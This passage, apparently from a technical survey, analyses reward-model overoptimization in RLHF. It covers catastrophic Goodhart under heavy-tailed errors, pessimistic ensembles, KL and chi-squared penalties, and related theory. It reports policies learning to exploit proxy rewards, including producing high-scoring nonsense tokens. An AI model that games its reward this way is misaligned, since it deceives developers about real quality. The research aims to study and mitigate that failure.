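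An ensemble of such length-only rewards would agree perfectly, so no pessimistic rule could have helped. The group's explanation is that repetitive padding lies far from the reference policy, so the KL penalty pushed the policy to lengthen its answers with description instead. Answers of equal length earned the same reward, so only the penalty distinguished between them. In that situation, a KL penalty influences which direction the policy moves.

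Early stopping would probably have reduced but not eliminated the lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues' policies produced, since both became more common as training went on. The factual summaries got shorter quickly, so training would have had to stop sooner to limit that change.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL penalty can also fail on a response that the reference policy almost never gives, if the reward model overrates that response enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this by writing the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. For example, a normal distribution is light-tailed and a power law such as x^(−3)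 is heavy-tailed.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as one likes. That policy is the reference policy with the total probability of responses scoring above a threshold t raised to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they raise the average reward by at least about c. As t grows, their share of the policy's output shrinks and the KL divergence falls toward zero.

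With the constant set to 10, the table compares a heavy-tailed error, which exceeds x with probability x^(−3), with a light-tailed error, which exceeds x with probability e^(−x).

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

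The proxy reward rises by about 15 points in every heavy-tailed row and by about 10 in every light-tailed one. With the light tail, the gain always requires a KL divergence of around 10 nats, because responses above t become rare too quickly as t increases. With the heavy tail, the required KL divergence eventually falls to almost zero. The same would be true for a gain of 10,000 points, so the penalized objective has no maximum for any β.

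True quality hardly changes if its distribution has a light tail. In the last row, the policy differs from the reference on only one response in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because optimization achieves nothing, although quality need not fall below its starting point. This failure differs from the gradual decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

When reward errors are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence limits the reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without bound. That would rule out ordinary overoptimization, but overoptimization still occurs. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse.

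They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model looked approximately normal. On random tokens, the evidence for heavy tails in that model's scores was ambiguous. They searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so extreme errors could still exist.

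Training may not find the low-KL policies in the proof by Kwa and colleagues, who note that other policies also have high reward and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. In the example, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses, so PPO is unlikely to sample one, and early stopping makes that even less likely. Best-of-n offers a firmer guarantee because it can multiply a response's probability by at most n.

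Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made proxy rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes. With a power of 8, for example, a score of 1.5 becomes about 26 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these rewards with a KL penalty and used a stronger reward model as the gold model. The gold reward rose and then collapsed.

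With Rényi divergence in place of KL, the gold reward rose and levelled off. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, so a very large ratio can raise it substantially even if the policy rarely gives that response. For the policy in the last row of the table, the Rényi divergence is 18.4 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats.

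The experiment supports the theory but does not separate the effect of the penalty's type from the effect of its strength. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout. Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so at the same β it penalizes the policy at least as much as KL does. Stretching the rewards also weakens any fixed penalty relative to them. A larger β might have delayed the collapse under KL.

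The group does not claim that ordinary reward models have heavy tails. But in a second experiment, without any stretching, the policy learned to produce token sequences, including nonsense, that a reward model scored highly. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the policy's rewards grew heavier, and an independent reward model's score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, that score levelled off. So a reward model can look safe on ordinary text and still have extreme errors that a policy finds during training.

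### What the worst-case rule does to a heavy tail

Neither Kwa's nor Zhang's group considers ensembles, so the following calculation is original. Suppose each of k reward models overrates a response by more than x with probability x^(−c), independently of the others. The worst-case rule overrates it by more than x only if all k models do, so

P(lowest error > x) = (x^(−c))^k = x^(−kc).

With c = 3 and five models, the exponent rises from 3 to 15. The chance of an error above 10 points falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10^15, so a policy that learns from its own samples would almost never encounter one.

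The tail is much thinner but still heavy, because any power of x shrinks more slowly than an exponential, so the construction in Kwa and colleagues' proof still works. For the three thresholds in the table, the KL divergences rise from 1.06, 0.15 and 0.0003 nats to about 6.6, 0.98 and 0.002. They are six or seven times as high but still fall toward zero. So in principle the KL penalty can still fail under the worst-case rule, although in practice the rule makes the dangerous responses extremely hard to find.

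Averaging helps far less than pessimism. The mean error of five models can exceed x because a single model's error exceeds 5x. For large x, this has a probability of about 5 · (5x)^(−3), or x^(−3)/25, so the exponent stays at 3. Pessimism should therefore have its clearest advantage over averaging when errors are independent and heavy-tailed. Eisenstein and colleagues found almost no difference between the two, which suggests that their policies were mostly exploiting other kinds of error.

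If all the models make exactly the same error, the lowest score equals any single model's score, and the exponent stays at c however many models there are. Partly shared errors fall between this case and fully independent errors. Suppose each error is the sum of a shared part with exponent a and an independent part with exponent c. The lowest score then contains the whole shared part plus the lowest of the independent parts, so its exponent is the smaller of a and kc. With a = 4 and c = 3, a second model raises the exponent from 3 to 4, and adding more models doesn't raise it further.

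Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, even when every model makes the same error. If no score can be more than 10 points above the average, a response that the policy gives once in 100,000 times adds at most 0.0001 points to the average reward, so the policy can no longer gain a large reward with almost no KL divergence. Ordinary overoptimization remains possible, because by the threshold given earlier, an error of 10 points is enough for a one-in-a-million response to dominate the policy's output at β = 0.5. Kwa and colleagues also suggest using a bounded or light-tailed reward to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that it can distort tasks in which extreme outcomes are real. For instance, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a very large loss than a moderately large one.

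## Whether pessimism only moves the peak of the gold-reward curve

Pessimism can raise the peak of the gold-reward curve as well as delay it. In PPO experiments without a KL penalty, pessimistic ensembles have reduced the fall in gold reward after the peak but not removed it. Best-of-n experiments with such ensembles show no fall, but they stop at 12,500 samples.

Suppose that gold reward rises to a peak and then falls during training against a single reward model. A pessimistic ensemble might delay that peak without raising it. A developer who could stop the single-model run at its peak would then gain nothing from the ensemble except more room for error in choosing when to stop. The peak might instead be later and higher, so that no stopping point on the single-model run could match it. Or the gold reward might never fall, and early stopping would be unnecessary.

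### Why the height of the peak matters more than its position

Researchers plot gold reward against training steps, KL divergence or proxy reward. Changing the horizontal axis moves the peak sideways but doesn't change its height, if the quantity on the axis keeps increasing during the run. The choice of axis can therefore explain a later peak but not a higher one.

When gold reward is plotted against training steps, anything that slows learning delays the peak. By time t, the idealized optimizer has multiplied each response's probability by exp(t · r), where r is the response's score, so halving every score doubles the time to the peak and changes nothing else. PPO is probably less sensitive to the scale of the scores. Gao and colleagues expect rescaling to have little effect because the Adam optimizer adjusts for the scale of the loss. But a pessimistic score can slow PPO in other ways,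 for example by shrinking the differences between good and bad responses relative to the noise.

Policy changes unrelated to the reward move the peak to the right when gold reward is plotted against KL divergence, which partly explains why PPO peaks at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two optimizers looked far more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

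Proxy reward is a poor axis for comparing a single reward model with a pessimistic ensemble, because the two runs maximize different scores. A pessimistic score of 2 and a single model's score of 2 don't represent the same amount of optimization. Comparing them would require plotting both runs against a common score, such as the ensemble's mean.

Papers can differ in what they report as KL divergence. In their PPO runs, Coste and colleagues estimate it as half the average squared log-ratio between the two policies. If they applied this formula to whole responses, the estimate is at least half the square of the true divergence, so the value of 150 at which they cut their plots would correspond to at most about 17 nats. If they applied it token by token, this limit does not hold.

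### Gao and colleagues' fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas that fit their gold-reward curves well. They use d = √KL as the measure of distance and set the gold reward of the starting policy to zero:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two optimizers. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly it bends downward. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

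| Optimizer | Distance d at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(a/b − 1) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |

One figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

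If pessimism only shifts the peak, it stretches the curve horizontally by some factor k, so the new curve is R(d/k). For best-of-n, a becomes a/k and b becomes b/k². The peak moves from a/(2b) to ka/(2b), but its height stays at a²/(4b) because the factors of k cancel. In the reinforcement learning formula, a becomes (a + b · log k)/k and b becomes b/k, and the peak again moves k times as far out without changing height.

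An experimenter can test this by fitting the best-of-n curve with and without pessimism and comparing a²/b. Equal values indicate that pessimism only moves the peak, and a larger value with pessimism indicates a higher peak. The invented numbers below illustrate both cases.

| Best-of-n curve | a | b | KL at the peak | n at the peak | Height of the peak | Gold reward at n = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
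| Single reward model | 1 | 0.25 | 4 nats | 150 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Pure shift, k = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 9 nats | 22,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Half the downward bend | 1 | 0.125 | 16 nats | 24 million | 2.0 | 1.85 |

At n = 12,500, both altered curves are above the single model's, and neither has begun to fall. An experimenter who checked only the final reward, or only whether the curve had fallen, could mistake the pure shift for a real improvement. Comparing each curve's highest point with the single model's peak of 1.0 avoids this mistake, because a curve that is only shifted cannot exceed that peak.

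A pure shift also lowers gold reward early on. At a distance of 1 nat, the single model in the table has a gold reward of 0.75, and the shifted curve has 0.56. If a pessimistic ensemble does at least as well as the single model while both are improving, and its gold reward starts to fall later, then pessimism has done more than stretch the distance axis.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of reward error. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy reward then raises the expected gold reward by

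variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

per point. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. Averaging five models with independent noise would cut the noise variance to a fifth and raise the return to 0.83 points. In neither case does the gold reward ever fall. The group therefore attributes the fall, and most of b, to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

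On this reading, reducing noise raises a, and correcting errors on unfamiliar responses lowers b. Either change makes the peak higher. Moving the peak without changing its height requires a to fall, which happens if the policy gains less gold reward for each unit of distance from its starting point.

The experiments with single reward models show that the peak's position and height can change separately. In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had about the same a and a smaller b, so their peaks were later and higher. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but the larger policy had gained less gold reward by then.

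### An example with three responses

The following example is invented. The reference policy gives an ordinary response 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time and a flawed one 0.1% of the time. Their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2, but a single reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. With no KL penalty and the idealized optimizer, the gold reward at time t is

(0.099 · e^t − 0.002 · e^(3t)) / (0.9 + 0.099 · e^t + 0.001 · e^(3t)).

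The gold reward starts at 0.097 and peaks at 0.20 when t is about 1.24. By then the policy gives the good response 27% of the time and the flawed one 3%. The flawed response then takes over, and by t = 2 the gold reward is below zero.

The table shows what happens when a pessimistic rule changes the scores.

| Scores for ordinary, good and flawed | Time of peak | KL at the peak | Highest gold reward |
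|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 (single model, or an error shared by the whole ensemble) | 1.24 | 0.20 nats | 0.20 |
| 0, 0.5, 1.5 (all scores halved) | 2.48 | 0.20 nats | 0.20 |
| 0, 1, 1.5 (flawed response partly corrected) | 4.09 | 1.73 nats | 0.69 |
| 0, 1, 1.1 (flawed response almost corrected) | 7.24 | 2.25 nats | 0.93 |
| 0, 1, 0 (flawed response corrected) | No peak | Approaches 2.31 nats | Approaches 1 |
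| 0, 0.5, 3 (good response lowered by mistake) | 0.77 | 0.02 nats | 0.12 |

Halving all the scores changes only when the gold reward peaks during training, and leaves the curve of gold reward against KL divergence unchanged. A partial correction raises the peak gold reward from 0.20 to 0.69. At a KL divergence of 0.20 nats, where the single-model curve peaks, the partly corrected score already gives a gold reward of 0.31.

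When all the reward models share an error, pessimism leaves the curve unchanged. Afrin and Shihab proved that such an error can't be detected from the scores. Pessimism can also lower the peak, as in the last row, where the models disagree about the good response but all overrate the flawed one.

The fall in gold reward disappears only when the flawed response scores no higher than the good one. At a score of 1.1, the flawed response still ranks highest, so it eventually dominates, but slowly. The gold reward is still 0.79 at t = 20, about 16 times the t of the original peak, and falls to −0.5 at about t = 46.

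This holds beyond the example, because without a KL penalty the idealized policy always ends at the highest-scoring of all the texts it could write. A pessimistic ensemble therefore prevents any fall in gold reward only if that text's gold reward is about as high as the best the policy reaches along the way. That is hard to achieve with five similar reward models. Pessimism can much more easily lower the scores of most overrated responses, which is enough to make the peak later and higher.

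### Measurements of the peak

The clearest comparison of peak heights uses a single reward model with an uncertainty penalty instead of an ensemble. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A response with a large prediction error is probably unfamiliar, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. They applied it to best-of-n with up to 512 samples (5.2 nats of KL divergence) from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured quality by whether the final answer was correct, instead of using a gold reward model.

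| Questions | Reward alone, peak | Reward alone, n = 512 | With penalty, peak | With penalty, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the peak rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the drop after the peak shrank from about 8 points to 1.5. If the penalty had only shifted the peak, its height would have stayed at 79.3%. The penalty also changed how responses ranked. For one question, it moved a long, wrong answer that the reward model had ranked first among 1,000 candidates to 996th place. For another question, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first.

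The evidence for a higher peak is weaker on the other two sets, where the confidence intervals for the peaks overlap. The small network had learned only from responses to GSM8K questions. On these two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response gave higher peaks (13.6% and 22.9%) than either method in the table. Part of the benefit may therefore come from choosing conventional, correctly formatted answers.

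Yu and colleagues also tried a version of the penalty based on the features of a random network, which are a weaker guide to whether the reward can be trusted. At a fairly strong setting on GSM8K, this version raised accuracy at n = 512 from 71.2% to 74.9% but lowered the peak from 78.9% to 78.1%, so a penalty can improve the end of the curve without improving the peak. At the same setting, the penalty based on the reward model's features gave a peak of 82.1%.

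Coste and colleagues tested real ensembles with best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. The gold reward never fell within this range under the worst-case and variance-penalty rules. With clean labels, this is weak evidence, because the group found it hard to observe a fall even with single reward models. When they flipped a quarter of the labels, single models overoptimized on average, as did the mean rule, but the two pessimistic rules did not.

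It is harder to tell whether the pessimistic rules also raised the peak. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to 30% higher than the single models' with clean labels and up to 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, part of that gain comes from avoiding the single models' decline. With clean labels the single models declined little, so the gain mostly reflects a higher curve, but the mean rule, which is not pessimistic, improved by about as much as the pessimistic rules.

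Even with noisy labels, pessimism had a small advantage over averaging at n = 12,500. The mean ensemble's choice had a higher gold reward than a single model's for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the worst-case rule and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The mean ensemble was past its peak by then but had not fallen far.

The single-model curves in these plots are averages over five reward models, which can lower their peak and make it easier for the ensemble's peak to look higher. If two runs both peak at a gold reward of 1 but at different KL distances, their average never reaches 1. The fairest comparison would be between the ensemble's peak and the average of the five models' separate peaks.

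With PPO and no KL penalty, the pessimistic rules gave a higher final gold reward than the mean rule and the single models, but pessimism alone did not stop the gold reward from declining after its peak. The higher final reward could reflect either a later peak or a higher one, since both would raise the reward after 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison at each method's best β is closer to a test of peak height. In that comparison, the ensembles reached higher gold rewards, though averaging accounted for nearly all of the gain.

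Another measurement suggests why some decline remained. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance between Coste and colleagues' reward models grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The penalty kept the policy mostly among responses on which the models agreed about as much as they had at the start. Any gold reward lost on those responses more likely came from errors the models shared than from disagreements between them, although a penalty this mild could also have let the policy exploit some disagreements.

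*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* gives the same explanation for the falls it found with ensembles of four. A proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving familiar responses, but on only 58.1% of those involving responses with tokens that its training data did not support. Such responses became more common as training continued. This shows that the proxy becomes unreliable, but not that all four ensemble members make the same mistakes.

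### What a finite run can show

If gold reward falls within the tested range, the method has not eliminated overoptimization. If the pessimistic curve rises above the single model's peak by more than the noise, pessimism has done more than shift the peak, even if the curve is still rising. But a curve that has not fallen by the last tested point could still fall beyond it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 PPO steps in a setup close to Coste and colleagues', with an almost negligible KL penalty (β = 0.0001). With a single reward model, the worst of the decline came only beyond about 200 nats, where the gold reward dropped below zero, so a plot cut at 150 nats would have missed it.

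They then repeated the process, each time collecting new comparisons from the latest policy and training another reward model. In some versions, the policy trained on the mean or minimum score from all the reward models so far. These models were trained on different responses, so they were likely to disagree more than models that differ only in their random seeds. The collapse disappeared, but a small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds in every version.

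Average rewards can also hide the start of a problem. Wolf and colleagues put proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions. Even in later rounds, when the average scores stayed close, the distributions drifted apart again at high KL divergence. This is a reason not to assume that a flat gold-reward curve will stay flat, though it doesn't prove that the reward will fall.

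Testing larger KL distances takes much more compute with best-of-n than with PPO. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, which reached a distance of 8.4 nats. Doubling that to 16.8 nats would take more than 50 million responses per prompt. They extended PPO to 10,000 steps and saw no fall in gold reward with the ensembles, but that run included a KL penalty (β = 0.01), so it cannot show what pessimism achieves alone.

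The best-of-n and PPO results may therefore differ because PPO can move further from the reference policy. A response that the reference policy gives once in a million samples will rarely be among 12,500, but PPO can make it common over many small updates. With the same ensemble, PPO could thus pass a peak in gold reward that best-of-n never reaches. A peak beyond 12,500 samples doesn't matter in practice to a developer who will never draw that many, but a PPO run can reach its peak if training continues.

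## What theory says about needing both a KL penalty and pessimism

In theory, pessimism can replace a KL penalty if it uses a valid lower bound on every response's reward, and a strong enough KL penalty can replace pessimism. A KL penalty as weak as those in the ensemble experiments can fail badly on its own. None of the theorems below covers an ensemble of five neural reward models, which gives no guaranteed lower bound.

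### Coverage and lower confidence bounds

Coverage describes how well the preference data represent the responses a policy would give. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the data. They measure coverage by a coefficient C, the average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. A larger C means worse coverage. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 tries, C is 1,000, and a dataset of 10,000 responses contains about ten copies of that response.

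That policy's KL divergence is only 6.9 nats. In general, KL is at most log C, so a policy can move far outside the data while its KL grows slowly.

Poor coverage is dangerous because maximizing an estimated reward selects for overestimates. Suppose one response has a true reward of 0.5 and appears 10,000 times in the data, while 100 others have a true reward of 0 and appear once each. If each observed reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate among the 100 will be about 2.5, and a policy that maximizes estimated reward will choose that response.

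A lower confidence bound subtracts an allowance for this uncertainty from the average observed reward. The allowance in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) is √(4 · log(2SA/δ) / N), where N is the number of times the response appears, S is the number of prompts, A is the number of possible responses, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 5%, the allowance in the example is 0.06 for the common response and 5.8 for each rare one. The common response then scores 0.44 and the luckiest rare one −3.3.

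If the bounds hold for every response, the chosen response is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of the truly best response. The loss is therefore at most twice the deduction for the best response, however uncertain the others are. This means the data need to cover only one good policy, which is called single-policy coverage. Without pessimism, the policy might choose any overrated response, so a guarantee generally requires all-policy coverage, where the data cover every policy the training could produce.

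This argument applies to fixed data. A learner that can collect new data often tries uncertain responses instead, to find out whether their high scores were mistakes.

### Pessimism without a KL penalty

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied this argument to RLHF. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. From n comparisons, they find the weights that best fit the labels (the maximum-likelihood estimate) and a region around them that contains the true weights with high probability. They choose the policy whose lowest average reward across the weights in that region is highest.

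This policy's loss is at most proportional to √(d/n) times a measure of how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In one problem with four responses, maximizing the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average no matter how many comparisons are used, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

Neither policy uses a KL penalty, so the theorem shows that pessimism can work without one, but not that it works better than a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty in InstructGPT is a practical form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover, but they don't prove that it has the same guarantee.

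Their lower bound, like an ensemble, needs a common zero point. Without one, the uncertainty about a response's reward can be infinite even when the data precisely determine its advantage over another response. The group therefore measures uncertainty relative to a reference point, such as the most common features in the data.

### Loosening the penalty on a reward fitted to rare comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reproduce overoptimization with only three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between the first and second responses, but only one between the first and third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives it an infinitely higher score than the first, because the likelihood of that single label keeps rising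 as the gap between their scores grows.

A KL penalty can hide this error while the penalty is strong enough. Suppose training stops when the fitted scores are 1, 0 and 5, and the reference policy gives the third response once in 1,000 tries and the other two equally often. The best policy then has a gold reward of 0.50 with an infinite penalty, 0.68 at β = 1, 0.14 at β = 0.5 and almost zero at β = 0.25.

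Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons n, there is a three-response problem in which a policy trained without the penalty loses the full point of reward with probability at least 9%. The problem changes with n because the third response always gets a 1/n share of the comparisons. If the shares stayed fixed as n grew, the fitted reward would converge to the true one.

In their simulation, with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 responses, the pessimistic version overoptimized too. They attribute this to unbounded scores, since a finite deduction cannot offset an infinite score. The guarantee assumes bounded scores. They ran only one random seed, but the result still matters for neural reward models, whose scores often have no fixed limit.

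### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that KL regularization is too weak to serve as pessimism. Let ε be the typical error of the learned reward differences on responses from the reference policy. For a policy with coverage coefficient C, the average error can grow to about ε√C. A KL penalty grows no faster than β · log C, so it can be much smaller than the error.

The chi-squared divergence equals the coverage coefficient C, up to a constant shift and scale. A chi-squared penalty of βC eventually outgrows the error, which is at most ε√C, and the difference ε√C − βC never exceeds ε²/(4β). With ε = 0.01, β = 0.05 and C = 10,000, the error can reach 1 point, the KL penalty is at most 0.46 points, and the chi-squared penalty is 500 points.

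Their algorithm combines the KL and chi-squared penalties by replacing the log of the probability ratio in DPO with the ratio plus its log. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty alone lets the policy multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the combination limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. The derivation depends on the KL term, but reducing its weight relative to the chi-squared term doesn't change the guarantee.

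With a suitable β, the resulting policy trails any comparison policy by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. The theorem assumes that the language model can represent the best penalized policy and that rewards have a limited range. The constant includes a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when R = 5. The best β also depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know.

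An example in the paper shows how the two penalties differ. With n = 1,000 comparisons, it has these four responses:

| Response | Share under the reference policy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 |
| Common and bad | 49.9% | 0 |

About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data. The developer knows that one is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. If the reward model swaps the two values, the paper's formulas give the following losses compared with always choosing the safe response.

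| β | KL penalty | KL plus chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.105 |
| 0.14 | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.003 |

The same β imposes a stronger total penalty in the last column, so it is fairer to compare each column's best entry. The KL penalty does best near β = 0.14, where its loss is about ten times that of the combination at β = 0.05. A well-tuned KL penalty still avoids most of the damage here. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that a KL penalty can do badly at every β.

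### An adversarial reward with a KL penalty

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) keeps the KL penalty and makes the reward pessimistic as well. It looks for the policy π that maximizes

min over r of { η · E[r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) },

where y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from a fixed baseline policy, L(r) measures how badly the reward function r fits the preference data, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. The adversary can lower the reward of the policy's responses relative to the baseline's, but pays for contradicting the data. Where the comparisons say little about a response, lowering its score costs almost nothing.

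This adversary chooses from a class of reward functions, whereas the adversary in the effective-reward formula for ensembles can only reweight the existing models. It could therefore correct a mistake that five trained models share, if another function in the class fits the data about as well.

One practical version of the adversarial idea adds a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO. According to Huang and colleagues, its single-policy guarantees require a convex set of policies, meaning that the set contains every mixture of the probabilities of any two policies in it. Language models with a fixed architecture don't generally satisfy this. Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm can fail without convexity, as it does on the four-response example. Xu and colleagues instead argue that the KL term adds unnecessary pessimism.

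### When the KL penalty is part of the goal

The results so far measure success by reward alone. More recent work takes the KL-penalized reward as the goal. It studies contextual bandits, in which a learner sees a prompt, gives one response and receives a reward.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL-penalized objective is easier to learn from fixed data. With penalty strength β and small ε, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best policy is proportional to 1/(βε), instead of the usual 1/ε². The penalty curves the objective around its maximum, so small reward errors reduce the learned policy's performance by an amount proportional to their square.

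Their proof combines the KL penalty with a lower confidence bound on the reward. The loss is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error under some policy between the learned one and the optimal one. That intermediate policy may give high probability to rare, overrated responses if the reward can be wrong in either direction, so the data must cover them too. When every error is an underestimate, moving from the learned policy to the optimal one shifts probability toward the most underrated responses. The average squared error is then largest under the optimal policy, so the data only needs to cover that policy well. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) also uses a pessimistic algorithm and reaches the same 1/ε rate for a penalty that swaps the two policies in the KL divergence.

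Zhao and colleagues also find that replacing the KL penalty in the target with a chi-squared penalty removes the need for pessimism and coverage conditions. This fits Huang and colleagues' argument that a chi-squared penalty already supplies pessimism.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a KL penalty can be enough without pessimism. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best penalized policy keeps each response's probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover every optimal policy, up to a power of that factor. Maximizing the fitted reward with the KL penalty gives the same 1/ε rate without a lower confidence bound.

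The drawback is the size of that factor. For Bradley–Terry preferences, the number of comparisons in the theorem includes the constant (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1, 80 billion at β = 0.1 and 10^90 at β = 0.01. At the β that worked best for pessimistic ensembles in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the guarantee would be useless, even allowing for some difference in reward scale.

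These figures are upper bounds, so the method could do better in practice. But the four-response example shows that the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially in 1/β. The KL-penalized policy fails there until n exceeds roughly e^(1/(2β)), or about 22,000 comparisons at β = 0.05. It also does poorly when the penalty counts as part of the goal. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the policy falls 0.96 points short of the best regularized value, while always giving the safe response falls only 0.16 short.

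Ji and colleagues give the most complete account of how the benefit of a KL penalty depends on its size, for a table of S prompts and A responses with a separate reward for each pair. Here C is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their pessimistic algorithm's loss is at most

- SAC/(βn) when β is larger than √(SAC/n)
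- √(SAC/n) when β is smaller.

They prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If SAC = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the bound rises from 0.01 at β = 1 to 0.1 at the threshold, β = 0.1, and stays at 0.1 for weaker penalties. Below the threshold, the KL penalty no longer makes learning easier, but with pessimism the data still need to cover only the optimal policy.

In this algorithm, the pessimistic deduction depends on how often a response appears in the data but not on β. The theorem thus supports using both methods without tying their strengths together, whereas the ensemble formula with α = β does tie them.

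### Why the answers differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different goals and assumptions.

| Work | Goal | Data must cover | Result for fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (2023) | Reward | The best policy | Pessimism works without a KL penalty |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward | The comparison policy | A KL penalty can fail; a chi-squared penalty supplies pessimism |
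| Zhao and colleagues; Ji and colleagues | Reward minus KL penalty | The optimal policy | Pessimism and a KL penalty together are nearly optimal |
| Wu and colleagues | Reward minus KL penalty | The reference policy | A KL penalty is enough, at a cost exponential in 1/β |

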